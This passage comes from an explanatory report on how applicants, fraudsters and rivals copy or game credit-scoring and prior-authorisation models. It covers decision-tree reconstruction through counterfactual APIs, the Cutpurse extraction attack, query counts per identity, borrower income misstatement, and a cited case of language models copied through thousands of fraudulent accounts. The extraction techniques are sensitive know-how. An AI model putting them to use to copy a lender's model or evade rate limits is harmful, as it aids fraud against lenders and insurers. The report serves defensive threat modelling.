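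The tree attack also assumes that the sender can set every field, which could be true of a partner API that accepts complete feature rows. If a consumer fills in a form and the lender fetches the bureau data itself, an attacker can't set the bureau fields and can map only the part of the tree reachable with one person's bureau record.

BigML disputed that its platform had a security problem. *Hype or Reality?*, a post by atakancetinsoy on the company's blog, pointed out that customers could already download their own models and that none were charging others for predictions. An owner who did charge could raise the price enough to make copying too expensive. The post also argued that the exact method worked only on single trees, and that BigML could easily detect and throttle a systematic search.

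The post responds to the charge that customers could avoid paying fees, but a lender has more to fear from someone rehearsing a fraudulent application. The post gives no figures for how well throttling works. The two sides broadly agreed that complex models would be harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was true of ensembles of many trees, though they hadn't tested any.

### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

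Nine years later, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed how to copy such ensembles exactly if the API returns counterfactuals as well as scores. A counterfactual shows what would have to change in an application to get a different decision, such as approval. In the paper's Tree Reconstruction Attack, the attacker submits an application and a range of permitted values for each feature, and the API returns the nearest application within those ranges that gets a different decision.

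The attack treats the full set of possible applications as a box. It queries the application at the centre. If a counterfactual exists, the attack splits the box at the value where the decision changed and adds both halves to a list of boxes to query. If none exists, every application in the box must get the same decision, so the box needs no further queries. The attack ends when the list is empty.

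Suppose a lender's decision tree declines anyone with a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) above 40%, and anyone else with an income below $30,000. Incomes run from zero to $100,000, and the API treats $1,000 of income as equal to one point of DTI.

| Box | Centre | Decision | Nearest different decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | $50,000, DTI 50% | Decline | DTI of 40% | Split at 40% |
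| DTI above 40% | $50,000, DTI 70% | Decline | None | All declined |
| DTI up to 40% | $50,000, DTI 20% | Approve | Income just below $30,000 | Split at $30,000 |
| DTI up to 40%, income below $30,000 | $15,000, DTI 20% | Decline | None | All declined |
| DTI up to 40%, income $30,000 or more | $65,000, DTI 20% | Approve | None | All approved |

Five requests copy the whole tree. If *s*₁ is the number of thresholds on the first feature, *s*₂ the number on the second and so on, the formula Khouna and colleagues give for the worst case simplifies to:

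requests ≤ 2 × (*s*₁ + 1) × (*s*₂ + 1) × … − 1

The limit is seven for the example and 8,191 for six features with three thresholds each, and it grows quickly with every further feature. Once the list is empty, the copy is guaranteed to agree with the original on every possible input, a guarantee no earlier attack on tree ensembles offered. Khouna and colleagues also proved that no other method that repeatedly splits boxes can have a better worst-case ratio of requests made to the minimum number needed.

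In practice, the attack needed far fewer requests than the worst case. On COMPAS, a data set about American criminal defendants, it copied random forests of 5 to 100 trees in an average of 74 to 148 requests. The 100-tree forest had about 6,900 nodes and took 130. Large forests contain a lot of repetition, so a much smaller tree can reproduce their decisions. But Khouna and colleagues attacked forests on no other data set, and COMPAS had only five features, three of them with two possible values. A lender with hundreds of features can't assume that its own forest could be copied in so few requests.

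The attack also needs an API that returns the nearest counterfactual within limits chosen by the caller. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that deployed explanation services rarely do this. The second row of the table shows why the limits are necessary. If the attacker asked about an applicant with a DTI of 70%, an ordinary service would suggest lowering it to 40%, which the attacker already knows, but would never confirm that everyone above 40% gets declined.

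A service could return nearest counterfactuals to its callers. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several exact methods for finding them in tree ensembles and promises a free software library. A lender that plans to use one of these methods should not let callers choose the limits.

### What Cutpurse found about explanations

Magara and colleagues asked whether explanations help an attacker who already receives probabilities. They began with an older attack, Autolycus, which uses the output of two common explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to a score. LIME fits a simple model to the area around one application and returns weights for ranges of values, such as an income between $40,000 and $62,000. The ends of these ranges are bin edges.

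Autolycus uses the explanation's ranking of features to decide which to change next. Magara and colleagues replaced that choice with a random one and compared the results across six data sets and five types of model. Compared with random choice, the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points and the LIME ranking by 0.64, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. Individual results ranged from a loss of 15.4 points to a gain of 9.8, with no pattern an attacker could use to decide when to trust the ranking.

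LIME's bin edges were more useful, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 points on crop data. But by default these edges are the quartiles of the data supplied to LIME, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. In the 12 cases where the service's edges had clearly helped, edges calculated this way worked about as well. For one crop model, a single example of each crop was enough to match the gain from the service's edges.

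The new attack, Cutpurse, never requests an explanation. It calculates its own bin edges, generates varied inputs, and picks pairs that received different answers. It then halves the gap between the inputs in each pair eight times to get close to the point where the decision changes. It was limited to 1,000 queries, or 100 on the smallest data set. On data with continuous features, its fidelity was 7 points higher than that of Autolycus with full explanations, and 16 points higher when the service withheld the bin edges from Autolycus.

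Cutpurse's advantage over Autolycus, an older attack, shrank when queries were tightly limited. With 100 queries, Cutpurse sometimes did worse because it could use up to 55 of them on preparation. With 250, it did better than Autolycus in the examples reported.

Cutpurse assumes that the attacker has some realistic data from the same population, receives probabilities and builds a copy using the same type of model as the original. A rival lender might easily meet the first condition, and a fraud ring could try public loan records. None of the six data sets concerns credit. The closest is the census income data, where Cutpurse's copy of a random forest reached 87.5% fidelity. An attack that chose features at random and used no bin edges reached 81.0%, so most of that agreement was easy to obtain.

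### What reasons reveal to declined applicants

These results suggest that the reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant should add little to an attempt to copy its model. "Debt-to-income ratio too high, income too low" ranks two features without revealing a weight or a threshold, and an applicant gets such a list only once per application. Autolycus received a ranking with every query, and the rankings barely helped it.

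An endpoint that returns exact counterfactuals reveals much more. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that a single counterfactual can expose the whole decision boundary of a logistic regression. The applicant in the first example has an income of $50,000 and a DTI of 30%. If the service treats the two inputs as unrelated and measures nearness by straight-line distance, it would suggest lowering the DTI by 3.95 points and raising income by $790. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the ratio of these changes, 5 to 1 with income in thousands of dollars, is also the ratio of the weights. The suggested application lies on the boundary, which fixes the boundary's position.

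The number of counterfactuals an attacker needs depends heavily on the distance measure. If the service adds up the absolute changes instead, it would suggest changing only the DTI, and the attacker would need one more counterfactual than there are inputs. Both results assume exact answers and inputs that can take any value.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. One study used counterfactuals for about 1,000 queries to copy a census income model with 93% fidelity. Returning several different counterfactuals for each query made copying easier.

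Approximate counterfactuals break the guarantee of the Tree Reconstruction Attack, but Khouna and colleagues found that older attacks, which train a copy on the answers, often did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. Approximate counterfactuals tend to be more varied and so cover more of the model. A lender that offers counterfactuals should therefore limit their number as well as their precision, for example by giving each applicant one rounded suggestion about their own application.

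Explanations can also expose people's data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which someone learns how a service's SHAP values relate to its inputs, then obtains another customer's report and works out the private data behind it. The attack succeeded against services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In another study, on home-equity credit data, an attack using the distance to a counterfactual correctly identified 5.1% of the people in a model's training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those who weren't. On some other data sets, this method did little better than guessing.

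A rate limit offers no protection once someone has stolen a report, so the lender has to store detailed explanations as carefully as the applications and delete them when it no longer needs them.

### From query counts to rate limits

The time an attack takes depends on the number of queries, the limit and the number of identities the attacker can use:

days = queries ÷ (daily limit per identity × identities)

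At 20 queries a day per identity, an attacker needs 58 days to make the 1,150 queries used to copy the German Credit tree, or two days with 50 identities. The table applies the same limit to other attacks and rounds up to whole days.

| Attack | Queries | One identity | 50 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, API returns probabilities | 41 | 3 days | 1 day |
| 100-tree forest, API returns nearest counterfactuals | 130 | 7 days | 1 day |
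| Logistic regression, API returns decisions only | 827 | 42 days | 1 day |
| German Credit tree, API returns confidence scores | 1,150 | 58 days | 2 days |
| MOEVA search for one application, without a copy | 10,000 | 500 days | 10 days |
| Neural network, API returns decisions only | 108,200 | 15 years | 109 days |

Someone who wants one loan doesn't need 20 quotes a day, so a lender could allow each applicant only five every 30 days. Copying the German Credit tree would then take about 19 years with one identity and four months with 50. If the lender replaced its model every quarter, the copy would be out of date before it was finished. The 41-query attack would take eight months with one identity, but an attacker with 50 identities could still complete it in a day.

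These times are optimistic for the attacker because they assume that queries sent under different names can all contribute to one copy. When the bureau supplies most of the columns, each identity reveals a different part of the model, and the attacker needs more queries to combine the parts.

A fraud ring with 50 convincing identities could use them to apply for 50 loans instead of copying the model. Copying makes sense only if the ring can still apply for a loan with an identity after using it to request a quote. The low-effort quote requests that comparison sites send are therefore the most attractive way to copy the model, and they need a rate limit more than completed applications do.

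Attackers do split their queries across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic of language models being copied through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But opening a chatbot account is usually easier than passing a lender's identity checks.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how rate limits affect copying on a live lending, insurance or prior authorisation system. The query counts come from laboratory models and models that researchers trained themselves, and the days in the table are calculated rather than measured. It is also unknown how often anyone tries to copy a scoring model, how many identities they use or how many honest customers a given limit turns away.

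### What to count

A limit works only if it counts something that is expensive to replace. Each option also blocks some honest users.

| What the lender counts | How an attacker avoids the limit | Honest users it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account or access key | Opens more accounts or uses a broker's login | Brokers and comparison sites with many customers |
| Requests per device or network address | Uses several phones or rented connections | Families and offices that share a connection |
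| Requests per applicant, across all channels | Obtains more identities | People who get quotes through several brokers |
| Near-duplicate applications | Changes several fields at once | People who correct mistakes or compare loan amounts |

Counting by account suits the consumer form but not the agent portal. A broker who submits a hundred applications a day would reach a limit of 20 within hours, even if each client had applied only once. Raising the broker's limit to several hundred would let someone with a stolen login copy the German Credit tree within a week. Counting by applicant avoids this conflict because the limit doesn't depend on how many clients the broker has. A health plan can likewise count by patient when a clinic sends many prior authorisation requests.

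For this to work, a comparison site has to pass on enough information to identify a returning shopper, which it may be reluctant to do before the shopper has chosen a lender. One compromise is to give anonymous shoppers a broad price range and return an exact rate only for a named applicant. The site could also store each quote for a few days, so that reloading the page doesn't use up another request.

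Some repeated requests are much more suspicious than others. An honest borrower may well compare a three-year loan with a five-year one, or $8,000 with $10,000, but has less reason to try six different incomes. A lender can therefore allow many changes to the amount and term but few to income, employer or time in the job. The lender needs monitoring to spot subtler patterns across many applicants.

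### Coarser answers and charges per query

Removing detail from each answer increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression when the API returned probabilities, but 827 to match the original on more than 99% of inputs when it returned only the decision. Refusing incomplete applications would also have raised the number of queries needed to copy the German Credit decision tree from 1,150 to 1,722.

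Rounding the probabilities has a weaker effect. In the same experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop attacks on a multi-class form of logistic regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only the model's decisions. Most classification trees were easier to protect, because at three or four places many leaves gave identical answers and the attacker could no longer tell them apart.

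Rounding may do little to protect a single application, as the three-query example shows. If the API returns 0.45, 0.37 and 0.19, the attacker's weight for income is 27% too large and the weight for DTI is 18% too small. But the copy puts the lowest approved income at about $55,900, only around $300 above the true figure, because its errors largely cancel out near the incomes the attacker queried.

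Even an API that returns only decisions allows the seven-application search for the lowest approved income. If it also returns prices, an interest rate quoted to two decimal places can reveal almost as much as the score itself. A lender could round its rates to the nearest half point to reveal less, but some borrowers would then pay slightly more than their risk justifies and others slightly less.

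Charging for queries looks unpromising in consumer lending. For the total charge to equal the invented lender's largest loan, $15,000, the lender would have to charge about $13 per query for 1,150 queries, or about $366 per query for 41. Honest shoppers would go elsewhere at those prices. Charging partners only for quotes that don't lead to a loan would hurt honest partners too, since most of Upstart's legitimate rate enquiries never became loans.

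*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account extracts more information. This leaves the answers unchanged and adds little computing time for an ordinary user. But the difficulty depends on each account's history, so an attacker who spreads the work over 50 accounts gets easier puzzles.

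The invented lender's cheapest improvement may be to limit how many incomes one person can try. Solving the two-input model took three stated incomes, and the search by halving took seven. If the lender queried its payroll service as soon as an applicant stated a second income, and scored the verified figure from then on, neither method would work under a single identity. An applicant who had mistyped their income would only have to wait for the check.

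## What borrowers do when they can influence their score

Applicants have money at stake and a rough idea of what lenders like, but few have a copy of the model, or software that can find the most effective false answers. The theory of strategic classification predicts how people in that position respond to a scoring rule, and researchers have since tested the idea on real people.

### Why a lender raises its cut-off

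*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule, knowing that applicants will react to it. Each applicant then looks for the change that would win approval for the least money or effort, and makes it if approval is worth more than that. The lender wants to classify applicants correctly by their original features, even if they submit altered ones.

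Suppose a lender looks only at yearly income and loses money on anyone who earns less than $50,000. Approval is worth $600 to every applicant, and convincing paperwork costs $100 for each $1,000 of invented income. Nobody will invent $6,000 or more, because the paperwork would cost at least as much as approval is worth. There are 1,000 applicants, with incomes spread evenly from $40,000 to $60,000. In the last two rows of the table, 80% of applicants lie when it pays and the rest always tell the truth.

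| Cut-off | Applicants willing to lie | Bad loans approved | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | None | 0 | 0 |
| $50,000 | 80% | 240 | 0 |
| $56,000 | 80% | 0 | 60 |

With the cut-off at $50,000, anyone who earns more than $44,000 and is willing to lie gets a loan. Raising the cut-off to $56,000 stops all the bad loans, because someone who earns less than $50,000 would have to overstate their income by more than $6,000.

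The 60 good applicants who are refused loans all earn between $50,000 and $56,000 and tell the truth. Another 240 people in the same income range get loans by lying, and spend an average of $300 each on false paperwork even though their real incomes are high enough. If both kinds of error cost the lender the same, it gains from raising the cut-off whenever more than half of applicants would lie.

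The higher cut-off works only because lying has a downside for applicants. If the lender accepts any income an applicant states, anyone willing to lie can clear any cut-off, and the lender learns very little from stated income.

The best rule is harder to find when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change depends only on one number for the starting point and one for the end point. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to local optima, which are rules that no small adjustment would improve.

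Many lenders keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the lender's decisions. Other lenders retrain the model whenever its performance slips, but the model can keep cycling without settling. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule with three features, one of which was informative but easy to change. The ordinary method gave that feature a weight of about 3. People then manipulated it, so retraining cut the weight to about zero. People then stopped manipulating the feature, and the next round of training restored the weight. The weight was still swinging after 1,000 rounds.

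### Paying people in Nairobi to change their phone use

Some lenders in Kenya score people on how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated theirs and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

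The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which gave the researchers a record of their natural behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app rewarded or penalised one behaviour. One offer was 3 Kenyan shillings, about 3 US cents, for each text sent in the evening.
- In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners.

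The researchers wanted to know how people would behave once they had learned how to influence their score. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier account of the experiment, they held focus groups to find the best ways to change each feature and discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment.

The simple weeks showed how expensive each behaviour was to change. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each extra text or call is more trouble than the last, so that the total cost rises with the square of the change. The best response to a reward is then:

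change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost parameter

The last column of the table applies this formula to a reward of one cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost parameter | Extra actions per week for a one-cent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send the participant a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

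Texts are cheap to send and easy to ask for. Getting texts from many different people is much harder, because they all have to cooperate.

People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This variation matters more than the average change. If every participant sent ten extra texts, the researchers could subtract ten to recover the true counts. But when some people send 40 extra and others send none, the count partly measures how good each person is at manipulating it.

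The strategy-robust rule takes this into account by using the weights that best predict income after people have responded to them, whereas ordinary training fits the weights to people's natural behaviour. For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents per call made, subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents per call but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also ignored texts received and subtracted 0.12 cents per evening text.

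### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the complex weeks, some participants learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. Others saw the exact formula and had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The table gives the root mean square error in the payments across all the predicted characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
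| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead would leave the error only 9% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but its small advantage when hidden could be (p = 0.089). For income alone, the difference under disclosure was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance.

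Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone tended to guess wrong. On average they made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern held across the other characteristics. With the rule disclosed, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when it was hidden.

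Even when people were shown the formula, they did much less damage to the ordinary rule than the theory predicted. Björkegren and colleagues had expected the disclosed rule to have an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Their forecast for the robust rule was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. A lender that plans for applicants who always find the best response may therefore overestimate its losses and raise its cut-off further than necessary.

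Several differences make it risky to apply the percentages directly to lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and participants had no debt to repay. They also had to actually send the texts, whereas a loan applicant can type in a false income. In addition, the researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation.

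A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask people to estimate the costs. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including researchers and online workers, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In a simulation of a disclosed income rule, using the estimates still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. The estimates made no difference to a rule for predicting intelligence.

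### Misstatements in mortgage records

Nobody tells participants in a real loan market to manipulate their data, so researchers have to infer misstatement from patterns in the records.

In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) examined whether the personal assets that mortgage applicants reported clustered around round numbers. If applicants report truthfully, about as many should fall just below a round number as just above it. Significantly more borrowers reported assets just above, which suggests that some people with, say, $48,000 claimed slightly more than $50,000. Borrowers who reported assets just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where the average rate was 20%.

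The method can't identify which borrowers lied, because some people do have $50,500. A lender could still treat such figures as a reason to ask for a bank statement, but the signal would probably fade once applicants heard of it and started claiming figures like $53,200 instead.

Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, measured income overstatement by American zip code. They subtracted the growth in income reported to the tax authority from the growth in income on home-purchase mortgage applications, both from 2002 to 2005. If applicants' incomes rose 30% while residents' taxable incomes rose 5%, the measured overstatement would be 25 percentage points.

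The gap between income growth on mortgage applications and on tax returns was largest in zip codes with low incomes and low credit scores, where mortgage lending was growing fastest. These places later had high default rates and rising poverty and unemployment. Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty* reports that the two measures of income growth rose and fell together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005, when the correlation fell to zero for mortgages outside the government-backed market. Borrowers in that market segment typically faced looser credit requirements.

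A gap could also appear when richer people move into a zip code, because its home buyers are not a random sample of its residents. The later rise in poverty makes that explanation less likely, but data on whole zip codes can't show whether the people who overstated their incomes were the ones who defaulted.

In *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino disagree with Mian and Sufi about the mortgage boom. They find that mortgage lending for home purchases grew across the whole income distribution, and they say that overstated incomes explain none of their results. The dispute is mainly about who received the extra credit, so it doesn't settle how many applicants lied.

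Intermediaries that sold mortgages also supplied false data. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that their disclosures for 7% to 14% of loans contained false information about the borrower's housing equity, the part of the home's value not covered by debt. These loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than that of similar loans. The false information probably entered late in the chain of sales, so a more thorough check of the borrower's application might not have caught it.

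All of this evidence concerns mortgages, and much of it comes from the housing boom of the 2000s. Someone buying a house may be tempted to exaggerate by tens of thousands of dollars to reach the loan they need. Mortgage evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often people misstate their income for a $3,000 online loan or their mileage for a car insurance quote.

### What verification changes

Verification makes lying more expensive. Suppose the lender in the one-feature case starts querying a payroll service, so that each invented $1,000 now costs the applicant $500 in forged records. Nobody would invent $1,200 or more, so the lender could lower its cut-off from $56,000 to $51,200. It would then refuse 12 truthful applicants instead of 60. The check also benefits honest applicants near the cut-off, provided it is quick and accurate.

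A lender can deter lying by checking only some applications. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as missing from the theory. If the lender in the example checked a random fifth of applications and refused anyone it caught, a lie would succeed only 80% of the time. Its expected value would fall from $600 to $480, and the largest lie worth telling would fall from $6,000 to $4,800. If getting caught also cost the applicant $1,000, for instance through a fraud marker that other lenders can see, the largest lie worth telling would fall to $2,800. These figures assume that applicants know how likely a check is, so a lender that audits secretly loses much of the deterrent.

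Mortgage records support the idea that unverified figures are riskier. Garmaise found that reporting above-threshold assets raised the chance of falling behind by almost 25 percentage points overall, and by more than 40 points among applicants whose assets nobody had verified. One would expect this difference if verification had removed many of the false figures, leaving mostly true ones above the threshold.

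The applicants who go unchecked are rarely a random group. Before the Great Recession, many American lenders offered "low-doc" mortgages, which required little proof of income. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* attributes most of the extra risk in these loans to borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to. These borrowers were also more likely to exaggerate their income.

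This makes it hard to tell how many defaults verification prevents. Suppose the default rate is 10% among borrowers who prove their income and 20% among those who don't. Requiring proof from everyone might not lower the second rate to 10%. Some of the borrowers in that group would withdraw, and others would get smaller loans. Some may have exaggerated their income because they were already in financial trouble, and they might default even on a smaller loan.

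The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Many lenders verify the applications that look suspicious or involve the most money. Verified loans could then default more often than unverified ones, even if verification had stopped many bad loans.

The invented online lender, which checks income only on loans of $5,000 or more, has a similar problem. Comparing loans of $4,900 with loans of $5,100 could mislead it, because applicants who want to avoid the income check have a reason to choose the smaller amount. It can look for them with a version of Garmaise's method, by checking whether applications for slightly less than $5,000 are unusually common. A surplus would suggest that applicants had discovered the threshold, although some honest people may prefer to borrow less than $5,000.

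The lender could get a cleaner answer by picking 1,000 small loans at random and querying the payroll service only after paying out the money. If 120 of the borrowers had overstated their income by more than 10%, the true share among its small loans would probably lie between 10% and 14%. The lender could then compare the default rate of those borrowers with that of the rest. Checking before payment and refusing everyone who had lied would protect more money, but the lender would never learn how those people would have repaid.

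### How borrowers differ from laboratory attackers

Laboratory attacks can adjust several features together and keep the combination that lowers the score most. The mortgage studies found exaggeration in individual, obviously relevant figures, such as income and assets. People also hide what they own. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

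Borrowers who lie without knowing the cut-off seem to stop at a figure that looks good, such as the next round number, whereas an attack algorithm moves a feature until the decision changes or the feature reaches a preset limit. A tester could imitate these borrowers by rounding each declined applicant's income and savings up to the next $5,000 or $10,000, recalculating the debt-to-income ratio and counting the approvals. This would resemble ordinary misstatement more closely than a gradient attack or random noise would.

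Also, not all dishonest borrowers default. If borrowers without above-threshold assets fell behind at a rate near Garmaise's 20% average, about 45% of those with such assets fell behind and 55% did not. This gives testers another reason to alter good loans as well as bad ones. The University of Twente's benchmark appears not to have altered good loans.

The records rarely show who entered a false figure. The incomes in Mian and Sufi's data could have come from a borrower, a broker or a loan officer who wanted the deal to go through. Intermediaries have more practice than applicants and may know more about the scoring rule. After local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to research cited by Björkegren and colleagues.

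In the recorded case closest to a laboratory attack, a single fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared, according to a 2015 Bloomberg report quoted by Björkegren and colleagues. Checking stated income against a payroll service might not have stopped this, because the fraudster had learned which patterns of data the lender approved. The lender's best chance was to notice during those months that 30 apparently separate customers were behaving like one person.

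## What records and surveys show about prior authorisation requests

A clinic writes most of a prior authorisation request, and much of it is prose. The health plan's software has to process a doctor's notes as well as tabular data, so the tests for tabular models described earlier cover only part of the input. The clinic also has a stake in the decision, because it may not get paid if the plan refuses.

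### From clinical note to decision

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient with chronic back pain a steroid injection in the spine. The request typically goes through five steps:

1. The clinic checks whether the patient's plan requires approval. Four large American insurers require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but all four agree on only 3% of those codes, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026).
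2. The clinic sends codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, answers to the plan's fixed questions, and the supporting notes. One question might be whether the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy.
3. The plan's software confirms that the patient is a member and the codes are valid, then extracts facts from the notes, such as the dates of the physiotherapy.
4. The software compares those facts with the plan's coverage criteria.
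5. If the request meets every criterion, the software may approve it at once. Otherwise it goes to a clinician, who can approve it, ask for more information or refuse.

In the third step, an unjustified request may get through if the software finds the word "physiotherapy" in a note but misses that the patient declined it. A justified request may be held up if the doctor uses an abbreviation that the software doesn't recognise.

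Health plans initially refuse about one request in ten, some for clerical reasons, such as a missing document, and others because the plan and the doctor disagree about the treatment. The Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that it is often unclear at first which reason applies. Each round of submission costs the clinic an estimated $20 to $30 and the plan $40 to $50. Without software to do the work, a clinic that sent seven versions of a request to find out what the plan would accept would therefore spend $140 to $210.

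### The interface due in January 2027

Only about 40% of prior authorisation transactions are automated, and most of the rest still involve phone calls, faxes or other manual work. A federal rule, CMS-0057-F, will change that by requiring many plans to open a prior authorisation API by January 1, 2027. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, finalised the rule in 2024. It covers private Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

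According to Forvis Mazars' *Prior Authorization Using Automation to Reduce Denials* (2026), a clinic's software will be able to ask whether a treatment needs approval, find out which documents the plan requires, send the request and receive a structured decision. The rule also requires plans to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. In April 2026, KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* reported that CMS had also proposed requiring Medicare Advantage plans to answer drug requests within 24 or 72 hours, depending on urgency.

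The main change for a threat model is that a program can send hundreds of requests and record every answer, at almost no cost per request. The deadlines also limit how long a plan can hold a suspicious request to investigate it. But structured data makes it easier for the plan to spot contradictions and count requests by patient.

Some newer systems advise the doctor during the appointment. In one example from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy, and the software shows that it could approve 12 immediately and what a request for more would need. Like the counterfactuals discussed earlier, this advice could show a dishonest doctor what to change, but the benefit to honest users may be large. The vendor Optum reported 68% fewer refusals for missing information and 88% fewer appeals in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic.

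### AI on both sides

Clinics use AI to fill in forms, draft arguments that a treatment is necessary and write appeals. Health plans use it to sort requests and advise reviewers. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute held a workshop for senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Several participants described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges message after message about a single request. One healthcare provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions", so the provider's review queue kept growing.

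The workshop's report found no evidence yet that AI had reduced the average cost per claim after including the price of the software. Participants also worried that AI-written justifications could raise approval rates. Because they spoke anonymously and the report doesn't count how many requests turn into bot wars, the report is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

Clinics often have to guess which criteria a plan's software uses. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, the billing company quoted earlier, told TechTarget that the criteria can change after providers think they have worked them out, so providers have to reverse-engineer them again. A billing company that handles requests for many hospitals is well placed to do this because, like a broker who sees hundreds of loan decisions, it can compare many outcomes. Nothing in Sutter's account suggests that the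 clinics invent facts.

The two sides have to guess less when they cooperate. Ensemble and a national insurer have automated requests for radiology, using fields they know the insurer needs. Sutter reported answers within an hour and a 92% success rate, but did not define success. Workshop participants wanted plans to publish their medical policies in a form that software can read. Publishing them would also help clinics that are willing to lie, so plans would need to check more of the facts behind each answer.

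### The $2.3 billion estimate

The best-known figures on AI and medical records come from hospital bills. They are indirect evidence about prior authorisation, but the same notes and diagnosis codes often support both a bill and an authorisation request.

American insurers usually pay hospitals a set amount for each type of admission, and more if the hospital records a complication or a second illness. Coding intensity is the extent to which hospitals record these better-paid conditions. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attributed roughly a fifth of that rise to coding.

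The cost estimate is the difference between actual spending and what spending would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. This removes the effect of higher prices. But if patients had actually become sicker, the estimate would also attribute the extra cost of treating them to coding intensity.

The researchers therefore looked for diagnoses that became more common without a matching rise in treatment. One such diagnosis was anaemia from blood loss in childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion.

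| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, 2022 | Anaemia coded, 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 | Transfusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

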